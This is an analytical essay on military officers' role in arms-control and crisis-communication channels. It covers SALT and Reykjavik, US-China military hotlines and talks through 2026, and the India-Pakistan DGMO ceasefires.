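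The evidence is much better for the secrecy behind the story than for the story itself. Royal Allison says that discussing such matters with the other side would earlier have been close to treason in the Soviet Union. He also recalls a young American captain who asked a Soviet officer what his side called its missiles. The officer said they had no names. When the captain asked how the officer's friends knew which missile he meant, the officer looked up at the sky and said, "They know."

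Soviet diplomats also described how little they learned from their own military. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, said at a later meeting of former officials, whose transcript is in the National Security Archive, that for most of the period the military had not known how to talk to him. He knew the defence minister personally and learned a little more that way. He also said that the Americans were much better educated in strategic doctrine, and that he sometimes found it hard even to report to Moscow what they were talking about. Officers tried to fill this gap in knowledge. General Yuri Lebedev, a military expert with the delegation, says in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that his main job was to advise its members on military matters.

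Semenov chaired the Soviet delegation because of his rank, but he needed an officer to tell him what a given number would mean for Soviet forces. The General Staff therefore had great influence over details, but Ogarkov did not have the power to make a deal. The important deal in 1971 bypassed both him and the American delegation.

### The Kissinger-Dobrynin channel

Kissinger had a private White House channel to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) attributes its use for SALT to three factors. The talks were stuck, the White House wanted a settlement as opposition to the Vietnam War grew, and Nixon and Kissinger wanted to bypass their own agencies. Nixon and Kissinger did not tell senior national security officials about the private talks. The title of Burr's *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* (2007) suggests that even the Secretary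 of State was not told.

The arrangement nearly broke down in May 1971, when Semenov began accepting in Vienna a proposal that Kissinger had made to Dobrynin in Washington. Smith, his American counterpart, had never heard of it. "Apparently our channel is not working properly," Kissinger told Dobrynin on 11 May, according to the transcript in the State Department's *155. Editorial Note*. Nine days later the two governments announced that they would work that year on an ABM treaty and agree on some limits on offensive weapons alongside it. Moscow had wanted to settle missile defence first and leave offensive weapons for later. Royal Allison had strongly opposed separating the two, and although the Kissinger-Dobrynin channel offended him, the agreement it produced kept them linked.

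The private talks between Kissinger and Dobrynin produced only a loose agreement. Kissinger told Smith afterwards that he had pressed Dobrynin for a "political decision". When Dobrynin asked what this meant, Kissinger replied in effect that they should commit themselves to a deal before agreeing on all the "legalities", according to Smith's summary in *157. Memorandum of Conversation*. They also left a substantive issue unsettled, the level of submarine-launched missiles, which the American military insisted on including. The formula that eventually covered these missiles was so complicated that the Joint Chiefs had trouble working out what it meant. Royal Allison thought the final agreement was sound but the method was unprofessional and dangerous, because the Soviet delegation presumably knew about the private talks while the American delegation did not.

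After Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok in 1974, the written record of their understanding counted certain missiles carried by bombers but left out the word "ballistic", so Moscow could read it as covering cruise missiles too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, Kissinger gave up trying to correct it with Dobrynin and left it to the negotiators in Geneva as a technical detail. The Soviet negotiators there had a signed document and refused to change their position.

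Still, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger credits the private channel with the agreed approach to SALT, an agreement on access to Berlin and the arrangements for the 1972 summit. Two men who could speak for their leaders broke a deadlock that a delegation with a general on it could not. But one of them, by his own account, knew little about his country's nuclear plans, and an officer or a technical expert might have caught the mistakes.

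### The night session at Reykjavik

Ogarkov later became chief of the General Staff but lost the post in 1984. The National Security Archive's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), a declassified American assessment, links his removal to a dispute over how much the Soviet Union should invest in defence. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev succeeded him.

On 11 October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Hofdi House in Reykjavik. Gorbachev proposed halving long-range nuclear weapons, removing medium-range missiles from Europe and confining work on space-based missile defences to laboratories for ten years. That afternoon Reagan suggested that experts meet at eight in the evening and report by morning. He then instructed his team at the US embassy, according to the State Department's *138. Editorial Note*. Paul Nitze led the Americans, who expected to face the usual Soviet negotiators. Edward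 Rowny, a retired general on the American team, was surprised to find Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev in charge of the Soviet side. Rowny writes in his memoir that only one member of the Soviet team had attended the earlier expert meetings.

The Soviet record of the night is in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986). Nitze began by proposing ceilings of 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, with sub-limits that included 4,500 warheads on ballistic missiles and 3,000 on land-based ones. Akhromeyev had instructions to propose the simpler step of cutting every category by half from current levels. When the Americans asked for figures, he said the United States would go from about 1,020 land-based missiles to about 510, and the Soviet Union from 1,398 to 699. Nitze refused because the two sides would end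 up with unequal forces.

During a break, Akhromeyev reported to his leadership and returned with an offer of a 50 per cent cut that would leave both sides with equal numbers of launchers and warheads. Nitze welcomed this and asked whether they could write down 1,600 and 6,000. Akhromeyev said they could try if the Americans removed the other figures. Each side would then decide how to divide its warheads, which mattered to Moscow because it relied on land-based missiles and did not plan to build many bombers. Nitze reluctantly agreed to leave the sub-limits for later talks.

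The two sides still had to agree on how to count a bomber. Soviet negotiators had insisted for years that every weapon on a bomber should count the same as a missile warhead. Rowny explains in *Edward L. Rowny* that the United States could not accept this, because its bombers needed many weapons to get through Soviet air defences. Akhromeyev now proposed that a bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles should count as one launcher and one warhead, however many it carried. He compared such a bomber to a Minuteman with a single warhead. Long-range cruise missiles would count separately, so a bomber that also carried one would count as one launcher and two warheads.

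The rule favored the side with more bombers. A country with 100 bombers carrying twelve bombs each would have 1,200 weapons but count only 100 toward its limit of 6,000, so its actual total could exceed the ceiling. The rule predated that night. Rowny writes, in a passage on the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers site, that he had discussed it in September with General Nikolai Chervov of the General Staff and the diplomat Alexander Bessmertnykh.

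Nuclear cruise missiles on ships took up much of the rest of the night. Richard Perle of the Defense Department pointed out that their launchers looked exactly like the launchers for conventional missiles, which the US Navy had already deployed in large numbers. Akhromeyev answered that inspectors could go aboard and check, and that Soviet ships would be open to them too. He wanted a firm promise to find a solution, but Nitze offered only to "strive" for one. They eventually agreed that the two sides would find a mutually acceptable solution, without saying what it would be.

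Akhromeyev closed by saying that the work had "not led to great results". The State Department's *162. Memorandum of Conversation* records that Reagan told Gorbachev the next morning that, with a few exceptions, the group's results had disappointed him, though he understood that it had reached substantial agreement on strategic weapons. The summit then broke down over missile defence, but both sides kept the numbers. Akhromeyev and Nitze met again in Washington in December 1987, in the working group listed in the State Department's *247. Memorandum of Conversation*. The State Department's *250. Memorandum of Conversation* describes Akhromeyev going through the draft page by page and turning to the diplomat Viktor Karpov when a bracket puzzled him. The State Department's *243. Editorial Note* traces the joint statement that followed to their talks. The statement kept the two ceilings and the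 bomber rule, and added a sub-limit of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, the kind of limit Akhromeyev had refused at Reykjavik. The State Department's *283. Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the two sides later still disagreed about how many cruise missiles to count for each bomber, with the Americans wanting ten. The 1991 treaty included all of these terms and attributed ten cruise missiles to each American bomber and eight to each Soviet one.

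Akhromeyev knew the forces well enough to trade one limit against another without notes from a ministry. As chief of the General Staff, he could also offer inspections on Soviet warships, whereas a diplomat would presumably have had to win over the General Staff first. He was also more open in front of Soviet civilians than Ogarkov, who in 1969 or soon after had reportedly wanted to keep missile details from them. In 1986 Akhromeyev read out the number of Soviet missiles with two civilian advisers, Georgy Arbatov and Valentin Falin, at the table, and mentioned that Gorbachev had already given Reagan an inventory.

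### Authority, direction or verification

The Reykjavik record allows a comparison across several subjects that the same people negotiated on the same night. They agreed on ceilings for strategic weapons and quickly agreed to open talks on centres to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They got stuck on Soviet medium-range missiles in Asia, and did not agree on missile defence or on the aim of talks about nuclear tests. Akhromeyev was a marshal throughout, so his rank can't explain why they agreed on some subjects and not others, though it may have been necessary for the agreements they reached.

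Political direction explains more of the pattern. Reagan was committed to his missile defence programme and Gorbachev to confining it, and neither expert had a mandate to give way. Akhromeyev told Nitze that they were both "limited by our leaders' frameworks", and he made his one large concession straight after reporting to his leaders. According to the 1987 assessment, Gorbachev wanted a more active arms control policy to gain "breathing room" for his plans at home, and he rejected relying on military means alone for security. The Politburo met on 14 October to adopt a resolution on the summit. The attendance list in National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) includes Dobrynin, by then a party official, but neither Akhromeyev nor the defence minister.

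Gorbachev also received advice from outside the armed forces. A RAND study describes how civilian research institutes entered Soviet defence debates after 1985 and changed the content of military policy. Arbatov, who ran one of these institutes, argued with the Americans at Reykjavik. Officers like Akhromeyev no longer had the near-monopoly on knowledge that Ogarkov had tried to protect. This probably made it easier for Gorbachev to overrule the military if he had to.

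Verification explains which weapons the treaties covered better than it explains why the two sides signed treaties at all. SALT I counted things satellites could see, such as silos and submarines, and left out MIRVs, which satellites could not see. At Reykjavik, Akhromeyev accepted in principle an exchange of data, on-site checks while missiles were destroyed, and inspection of those that remained. Ship-based cruise missiles were still a problem because nobody could tell a nuclear one from a conventional one at a distance. Nitze had suggested at Reykjavik that night that the two sides could declare their plans for these missiles, and in 1991 they did roughly that, in political commitments outside the treaty. But better inspection would not have settled the dispute over missile defence, because the two leaders disagreed about whether to allow the tests at all.

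Politics therefore best explains the timing and the main bargains, while verification limited what the two sides were willing to make binding. Military authority mattered less in Reykjavik than in Washington, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### The Joint Chiefs and the Senate

The Joint Chiefs met Royal Allison on his return in 1972 and decided that SALT I was acceptable as a whole, despite the unequal numbers. As conditions, they asked for new weapons programmes, continued research and better intelligence. The Senate then approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2.

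Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with great influence on military matters, was unhappy with the result. At the hearings he asked Royal Allison to confirm that a Soviet first strike could destroy 96 per cent of the Minuteman force. Allison replied that he knew of no credible study with such a figure. Jackson asked for Allison's own calculations, but the Pentagon would not release them. In early 1973 Allison learned that he was losing his place on the delegation at Jackson's insistence. Allison, who recalls telling Jackson that he had ruined his career, retired that spring.

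Rowny replaced Royal Allison, who said the Chiefs had wanted an admiral. According to Rowny's account in the UNT Web Archive, Kissinger had traded the appointment for Senator Jackson's support of the ABM Treaty. Garthoff heard that Jackson had urged Nixon in June 1972 to change the whole delegation, and thinks Nixon may have wanted to anyway. The accounts differ on the motive but agree that Jackson helped choose the officer who would speak for the armed forces. The new delegation's civilian head was its only full delegate, and the other members were advisers. Politicians valued the military's approval enough to fight over it, which made that approval less independent than it looked.

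Later administrations also sought the Joint Chiefs' support. In a 1986 memorandum from Nitze's files, published by the State Department, Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff stressed the political importance of getting the Chiefs to concur, or at least not to object. But their support was not enough to get SALT II, the 1979 treaty that followed SALT I, ratified. The Chiefs called it modest but useful, while Rowny retired and campaigned against it. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. The Chiefs also supported START, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 6 in October 1992. Because the Chiefs backed all three treaties, nobody can be certain what would have happened to one they opposed.

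## US-China military channels from 1998 to 2026

For nearly thirty years, the United States has tried to build ties with China's military similar to those the US Navy had with the Soviet Navy after 1972. The two countries now have a consultation agreement, yearly policy talks, a telephone link, two memoranda, a working group on crises and occasional talks between regional commanders. But China has often closed these channels or left calls unanswered when relations were at their worst.

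### The mechanisms and who runs them

Several of the channels followed a confrontation. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces the talks on a telephone line between the two presidents, announced in 1998, to the Taiwan Strait crisis two years earlier. The two governments agreed on a defence telephone link in February 2008, after a year in which China had destroyed a satellite with a missile and refused to let US warships into Hong Kong before a storm. The working group on crisis communications dates from 2020, when the two governments were quarrelling over COVID-19 and closing each other's consulates.

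| Channel | Who leads it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), 1998 | Working-level officers from US commands in the Pacific and from the PLA Navy | Binding agreement, but only to consult |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks, mid-2000s | A US deputy assistant secretary (a civilian) and a PLA major general | Regular meeting without a binding text |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Defence ministers and the most senior officers | Written agreement to set up a line, with no known duty to answer |
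| Memoranda on notification and on safe encounters, 2014 | The two defence ministries | Political commitments |
| Crisis Communications Working Group, 2020 | In 2026, a US civilian director and a PLA senior colonel | Regular meeting without a binding text |
| Theatre commander talks, first held in 2024 | The admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific and the head of a PLA theatre command | Political commitment by the two leaders |

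The United States publishes the MMCA in its official treaty series, but the agreement lacks the kind of rules for ships that were agreed in 1972. Its delegations meet twice a year, according to Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) lists American participants from the regional command, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific air forces and the Coast Guard at the November 2025 session. They work for the commanders whose crews meet Chinese ships and aircraft, which makes the MMCA the closest of the six to the old naval reviews.

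The 2014 memorandum on safe encounters supplied some of the missing rules. It builds on the international collision regulations and on a code for unplanned encounters that Pacific navies had adopted earlier that year. Under a 2015 annex on aircraft, crews should keep a safe separation and avoid rude language and gestures. Like the 1972 agreement, the annex sets no fixed distance. The other memorandum covers how the two sides notify each other of major military activities, and in 2015 they named the telephone link as one way to do so.

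The policy talks are one step further removed from operations at sea. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) names Michael Chase, a deputy assistant secretary, and Major General Ye Jiang of the Central Military Commission's office for international cooperation, who met in Beijing for the eighteenth round. Ye also led the Chinese side at the nineteenth round, in Washington in December 2025. The U.S. administration had changed by then, and the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) names Alvaro Smith as his counterpart. Neither a deputy assistant secretary nor a major general is senior enough to settle a disputed question without consulting superiors.

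Despite these channels, exchanges between the two militaries fell from a peak of 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year in Trump's first term, according to Haenle (2021) in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*. A high-level dialogue that included both diplomats and defence officials began in 2017, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2019.

### The 2001 collision and other crises before 2022

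On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for eleven days. The MMCA, then three years old, covered this kind of accident but played no part in ending the crisis. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, telephoned the Chinese foreign ministry. The ministry took twelve hours to respond, according to Freeman and McFarland. Haenle credits the settlement to direct intervention by the two countries' leaders. The MMCA was of some use afterwards, when officers discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam that September.

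The usual argument for the defence telephone link is that it did not exist in 2001. But a direct line between the two presidents already existed in 1999, when NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Jiang Zemin still refused Bill Clinton's call for several days. China also suspended military contacts. In 2016 the crew of a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged the radio messages asking for its return, and then ignored them. The defence link was eight years old by then, but apparently neither side used it.

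Military channels have also had successes. Haenle, who was on the National Security Council staff in 2009, recalls that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the harassment of a US surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, by Chinese fishing vessels. In the autumn of 2020 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the defence link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Donald Trump was not about to start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial Track 2 contacts, which had passed Chinese worries on to the Pentagon.

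Haenle argues that critics of the channels look only at the failures, because an incident that two officers settle quietly never reaches the newspapers. That is probably true to some extent, though nobody outside the two governments can say how many such incidents there are. In the known cases, China seems to take the call when it needs to know what American forces are about to do, and to make the caller wait when the delay applies pressure. In 2020 Beijing thought an American attack might be close, and Milley offered information it badly wanted. After the 1999 bombing and the 2001 collision, China had a grievance, and Washington wanted it to hear an explanation in the first case and return a crew in the second.

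### The suspension of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. Days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it was cancelling talks between theatre commanders, the policy coordination talks and the MMCA meetings. The ministry kept its own channels open, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that November. The defence ministers also met that month, in Cambodia.

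In 1980, American officials decided not to postpone a naval review with Moscow because a Pentagon lawyer warned that the Soviets could treat a delay as a breach of a binding agreement. The MMCA is also binding, yet Beijing called off its meetings without any legal consequence. The difference may be in what Washington and Beijing each stood to lose. Moscow could have answered a breach by reopening detailed rules that the US Navy wanted to keep. The MMCA mainly produces meetings, so a government that doesn't want them risks little by cancelling them.

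The telephone link was not on the list of cancelled talks, but neither Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, nor Milley could reach a Chinese counterpart during the crisis over Pelosi's visit. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin asked for a call over the link, but China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused. The Chinese defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Freeman and McFarland note that Washington had understood the link to be for exactly this sort of event.

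Presidents Biden and Xi reopened the channels when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. They agreed to resume high-level military communication, the policy talks and the MMCA, and to hold telephone calls between theatre commanders. The policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the MMCA meetings in April. In September Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, spoke by video with the head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea, in the first call of its kind. Nothing in this sequence suggests that officers on either side could have restarted the talks on their own authority.

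### Fewer intercepts after 2023

The Pentagon's figures on encounters in the air are the best available test of whether the military channels changed behaviour. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, about one every four days and more than in the whole decade before. Including aircraft of American allies and partners, the total was nearly 300. American officials reported a marked decline after the Woodside summit, and the Pentagon's yearly report on China's military repeated the finding in December 2024. Officials do not seem to have published a later total to compare with the 180.

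The dates fit poorly with the idea that the channels restrained pilots, because both times the pilots' conduct changed before the meetings did. The surge began in the autumn of 2021, almost a year before China cancelled any meetings, while the MMCA and the policy talks were both still running. Officials were already describing the drop in early 2024, before the MMCA had met again.

A decision by China's leadership explains the pattern better. If Xi wanted calmer relations with Washington in late 2023, the order could have reached fighter squadrons within days, and the resumption of talks would be a second effect of the same decision. In May 2024, Australia complained that a Chinese fighter had released flares in the path of one of its naval helicopters over the Yellow Sea. Chinese pilots evidently could still fly dangerously, so their restraint toward American aircraft looks like a policy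 about the United States rather than a general improvement in how they fly.

The channels may still have helped keep the numbers low after the initial drop. Regular meetings let American officers raise a particular flight with the people responsible for it, as the Soviet reviews did. But the public record has no Chinese equivalent of the cases John Lehman described in 1983, in which one navy dropped a practice after the other complained about it. The count also has limits, because one side compiles it using its own definition of "risky" and the total depends partly on how many flights the Americans make near China.

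### Two views of a telephone line

American officials describe the channels as a safety measure. In their view, a line between headquarters costs almost nothing and matters most when relations are bad, so cutting it in protest makes no sense. Experience with the Soviet Union encouraged this view. Freeman and McFarland write that Moscow and Washington used their hotline dozens of times, and that officials who remembered this expected China to treat an incoming message as urgent too.

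Their title comes from the Chinese objection that a seat belt lets a speeding driver feel safe. Beijing does not accept that American ships and aircraft should operate near its coast at all. A code of conduct treats their encounters with Chinese forces as normal, and a working hotline makes those encounters less risky for the United States. Haenle reports that in 2021 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, told Washington not to talk about a hotline while it kept building up its forces in the region. Some of the Chinese scholars he cites go further and argue that uncertainty is useful to the PLA, because an American commander who cannot predict its reaction will be more careful.

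The Soviet case lends this argument weight. The 1972 rules did not help when the American and Soviet navies disagreed about where ships could go, as in the Black Sea in 1988, and much of the trouble between American and Chinese forces is about the same kind of disagreement. The Peking University scholar Hu Bo adds that Moscow and Washington were roughly equal in military power, whereas China is the weaker side and has less freedom to be open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says China prioritizes building a force that can retaliate, and keeping it secret, over reassuring the other side.

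Events in 2022 and 2023 went against the speeding argument. If the channels embolden the Americans, closing them should have made the Americans more cautious, but two US cruisers sailed through the Taiwan Strait before the end of August 2022, and surveillance flights continued throughout. The US Navy may have been a little more careful in ways outsiders cannot see. Still, the operations that Beijing objects to did not stop, which suggests that withholding contact works better for expressing anger than for changing American deployments.

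The silences also have a bureaucratic explanation. Freeman and McFarland write that lower-level Chinese officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk being accused of foreign influence, so nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response. That can take days. An American caller therefore can't tell whether an unanswered call in the first hours of a crisis is a deliberate signal or only means that the person at the other end has no instructions.

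Quieter channels have sometimes done better. From 1955 American and Chinese ambassadors held regular talks, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw, although their governments did not recognise each other. Freeman and McFarland describe the talks as possibly little more than organised shouting matches, yet credit them with lowering the risk of war at several points. The talks lapsed in December 1957, but the Taiwan Strait crisis of the following summer led the two governments to resume them, whereas later crises have tended to shut military channels.

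### Counterparts and sanctions

Even when both sides were willing to talk, they argued about who should speak to whom. In 2021 Austin tried three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Chinese media accused him of ignoring protocol by not asking for Wei, the defence minister. Haenle found this odd because an earlier defence secretary, James Mattis, had met Xu only three years before. He also noted that the two countries' diplomats had just resolved a protocol dispute before a meeting in Tianjin, which added to his surprise.

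Beijing's offer of Wei made some sense, since a defence minister is by title the natural counterpart of a defence secretary. But Austin also had reason to prefer Xu. The American defence secretary sits directly below the president in the chain of command, and Xu was one of two officers immediately below Xi. A Chinese defence minister commands no forces and spends much of his time receiving foreign visitors. Austin eventually gave way, speaking to Wei by telephone in April 2022 and meeting him in Singapore that June. Two months later, during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, he could not reach Wei.

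In March 2023 China appointed General Li Shangfu to succeed Wei. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian fighter aircraft and missiles, and Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted before he would hold talks with Austin. Washington replied that the sanctions did not prevent the two men from meeting. They shook hands at a dinner in Singapore in June 2023 but did not hold talks. China removed Li in October, a few weeks before the Woodside summit. Both he and Wei have since received suspended death sentences, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026).

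Li's removal made it easier to resume talks, but the US sanctions on him cannot have been the main obstacle. China had refused the call about the balloon a month before Li took office, when the minister was Wei, whom Washington had not sanctioned. MMCA meetings were between working-level officers and did not require Li's involvement. Admiral Dong Jun, who became minister in December 2023, did not receive the seat on the Central Military Commission that his recent predecessors had held. American defense secretaries thus gained a counterpart who would meet them but had less authority than Wei, let alone Xu.

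### From Kuala Lumpur to the 2026 summit

Dong in turn declined to meet Austin in November 2024, and China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the refusal as the first breakdown in a year. This time China refused only one meeting instead of canceling whole channels, and the MMCA met again in April 2025, early in Trump's second term.

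Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, met Dong in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025. They talked for about 75 minutes, according to a Taiwanese commentary, 愛傳媒's *東海、台海、南海緊張升溫 陸方改變態度將盡快簽署兩軍危機溝通與預防備忘錄* (2026). The Watch, an American military magazine, reported that Hegseth then announced they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual with little practical effect. Most of what Hegseth described did already exist. The MMCA met in Hawaii less than three weeks later, and the policy talks took place in December.

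Contact became more frequent in 2026, though not at every level. China sent a professor from its National Defence University and a retired diplomat, but no minister, to the yearly defence forum in Singapore in May, where Hegseth spoke. On 23 July Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, received a Chinese vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, so a diplomat was handling part of the military channel. The following week Alvaro Smith said that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" and that the Pentagon was repairing a "once broken" channel. He was speaking at a Chinese embassy event for the PLA's anniversary, as Robson reported in Stars and Stripes, and was not a neutral judge. His remarks were about the amount and tone of communication, and he offered no evidence on how crews behaved.

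Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Paparo met Yang Zhibin, the head of the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, at a conference of defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada, that ended on 2 September. 星島日報's *軍方先互動 太平洋司令晤解放軍東部戰區司令員* (2026), a report in a Chinese-language American newspaper, attributes the attention the meeting drew to the Taiwan Strait. In a war over Taiwan, Yang's forces would face the island and Paparo's would be the ones to intervene. Of all the pairings since 1998, this one comes closest to matching the two commanders whose forces would be involved in such a conflict.

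Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese account of the results, lists eight numbered items, including the AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In an unnumbered paragraph after the list, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The paragraph also includes a promise of further cooperation in the search for the remains of missing American servicemen in China.

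The American position is less clear. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the plan to speed up work on military crisis communications to both governments. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), says the same in its opening but attributes the memorandum itself to the Chinese foreign ministry, whose statement Wu found light on details. The Taiwanese commentary says that the list published by the White House does not mention the memorandum. If so, only China has publicly promised it, though the United States has not denied it. This reverses the usual roles, since Washington has long asked for better notification between the militaries. Partly for that reason, the commentary expected the two sides to sign soon.

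The follow-up has been at working level. The crisis communications group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by Cynthia Carras, a civilian director in the Pentagon's policy office, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy head of the PLA's bureau for the Americas and Oceania. According to the American account, reproduced in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides agreed that practical measures were important and discussed additional channels. The American account calls the meeting annual, while a Chinese defence ministry spokesman called it the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). If the count starts in 2020, that would make four meetings in six years. Asked about reports that Hegseth and Paparo might soon visit China, the spokesman said only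 that the two sides were coordinating on dialogues at different levels.

Neither side's account mentions a signed memorandum. In mid-November a Russian magazine, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the two governments hoped to agree on one before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen later that month. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, attributes the slow progress to disagreement inside the American administration. The report is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but it would be consistent with the memorandum's absence from the White House's list.

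The MMCA delegations met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (China Military Online, 2026) reports that they reviewed the past year's record under the 2014 rules for safe encounters and discussed topics for 2027. The stated purpose was to carry out the consensus of the two heads of state, and the Chinese statement on the crisis group used almost the same words, so Chinese officers are evidently talking because Xi wants them to.

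A new memorandum will add little if it only creates another line that either side may decline to answer. Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-based hotline that lets the recipient confirm receipt without giving a formal reply. A duty officer in Beijing could then show that a message had arrived without saying anything his superiors had not approved. This would help in the hours before China's leaders have decided what to say, though not if they wanted to keep Washington guessing.

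## India's military talks with Pakistan and with China

The Indian and Pakistani armies have a telephone line that both sides have used during fighting. Washington and Beijing have not used theirs this way. Indian generals have also held more than twenty rounds of talks with Chinese generals since 2020. Because the Indian army takes part in both channels, differences in their results are hard to attribute to how India chooses or instructs its officers. They may well come from differences between the two borders.

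The Line of Control divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. Generals from both armies drew it on maps in 1972, as the two governments had agreed at Simla, and both sides know where it runs. The trouble there is mostly soldiers shooting across the line. India and China have no agreed map of the Line of Actual Control between them, which India says is nearly 3,500 kilometres long and China says is about 2,000. Soldiers there almost never shoot, but trouble starts when patrols meet on ground that both governments claim.

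### The hotline and the ceasefire of 2003

The Indian and Pakistani armies each have a director-general of military operations (DGMO), who runs operations from headquarters. A hotline has connected the two DGMOs since 1971, and their staffs normally speak every week. India's DGMO is a lieutenant general and Pakistan's is a major general, one grade lower, but neither side seems to object to the difference. The Pioneer's *Pak agrees to keep LoC calm* gives these ranks for the DGMOs in office in 2021.

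In November 2003 the two DGMOs agreed by telephone to stop firing at midnight on the 25th. Pakistan's prime minister, Zafarullah Khan Jamali, had publicly offered a ceasefire in a televised speech two days earlier, and India had publicly accepted and asked to include the Siachen glacier, further north. Some later accounts also credit secret contacts between the two countries' intelligence chiefs. The officers only had to set the hour and pass on the orders. They signed no text, so there was no agreed definition of a violation or procedure for handling one. The ceasefire held well for some years and then gradually weakened.

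### February 2021

By 2020 the ceasefire had largely broken down. Indian government figures reported by The Wire show 5,133 violations along the Line of Control that year, with 46 deaths. Udayavani's *India, Pakistan agree to follow all ceasefire pacts* reports that a minister told the Indian parliament in February 2021 that there had been 10,752 violations in three years, in which 72 members of the security forces and 70 civilians had died. These are India's counts of Pakistani fire, while Pakistan counted about 3,000 violations by India in 2020.

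On 25 February 2021 the Indian and Pakistani armies published the same statement. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Joint Statement* (2021), their directors general of military operations (DGMOs) had spoken on the hotline and agreed to "strict observance" of all existing agreements and to cease firing everywhere along the Line of Control from the previous midnight. *India-Pakistan Ceasefire Agreement* (Hooda, Raghavan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a reaffirmation of the 2003 ceasefire. It is a political commitment on the scale used for the other cases.

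India later reported 380 violations for January 2021, 278 for February, and six for March to June combined. India alone compiled these numbers, and a "violation" can be anything from a single burst of rifle fire to an artillery duel, but no change in counting could produce a drop of that size. The firing also stopped at the time set in the statement, which is much better evidence of an effect than the timing of the decline in Chinese intercepts of American aircraft, which began before the military talks resumed. Nervous or careless soldiers would not all have stopped firing at midnight, so commanders must have been permitting or ordering most of the earlier fire.

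It is less likely that the two officers made the decision. Moeed Yusuf, then the Pakistani prime minister's adviser on national security, denied holding secret talks with his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, and attributed the ceasefire to private discussions between the DGMOs. But that April, Reuters reported that senior intelligence officers from the two countries had met in Dubai in January, and the United Arab Emirates' ambassador in Washington said his country had helped bring about the ceasefire. India also had a strong reason to want quiet in Kashmir. Its troops had been facing Chinese troops in Ladakh since the previous spring, and the first large withdrawal there had ended only days before the ceasefire.

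The wording of the ceasefire statement also suggests that the Indian government was involved. Dawn's *Pakistan, India agree on strict observance of all agreements, ceasefire along LoC* (2021) carries the Pakistani army's version, which matches the Indian one nearly word for word. In both, the DGMOs agree to address each other's "core issues and concerns". Pakistani diplomats have long used "core issue" to mean Kashmir, and it is hard to imagine an Indian general accepting the phrase without asking his government.

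The two officers made two promises in the statement. For four years they kept the promise to stop firing, but little came of the promise to address core issues. A Pakistani cabinet committee approved imports of Indian sugar and cotton at the end of March, but the full cabinet reversed the decision the next day.

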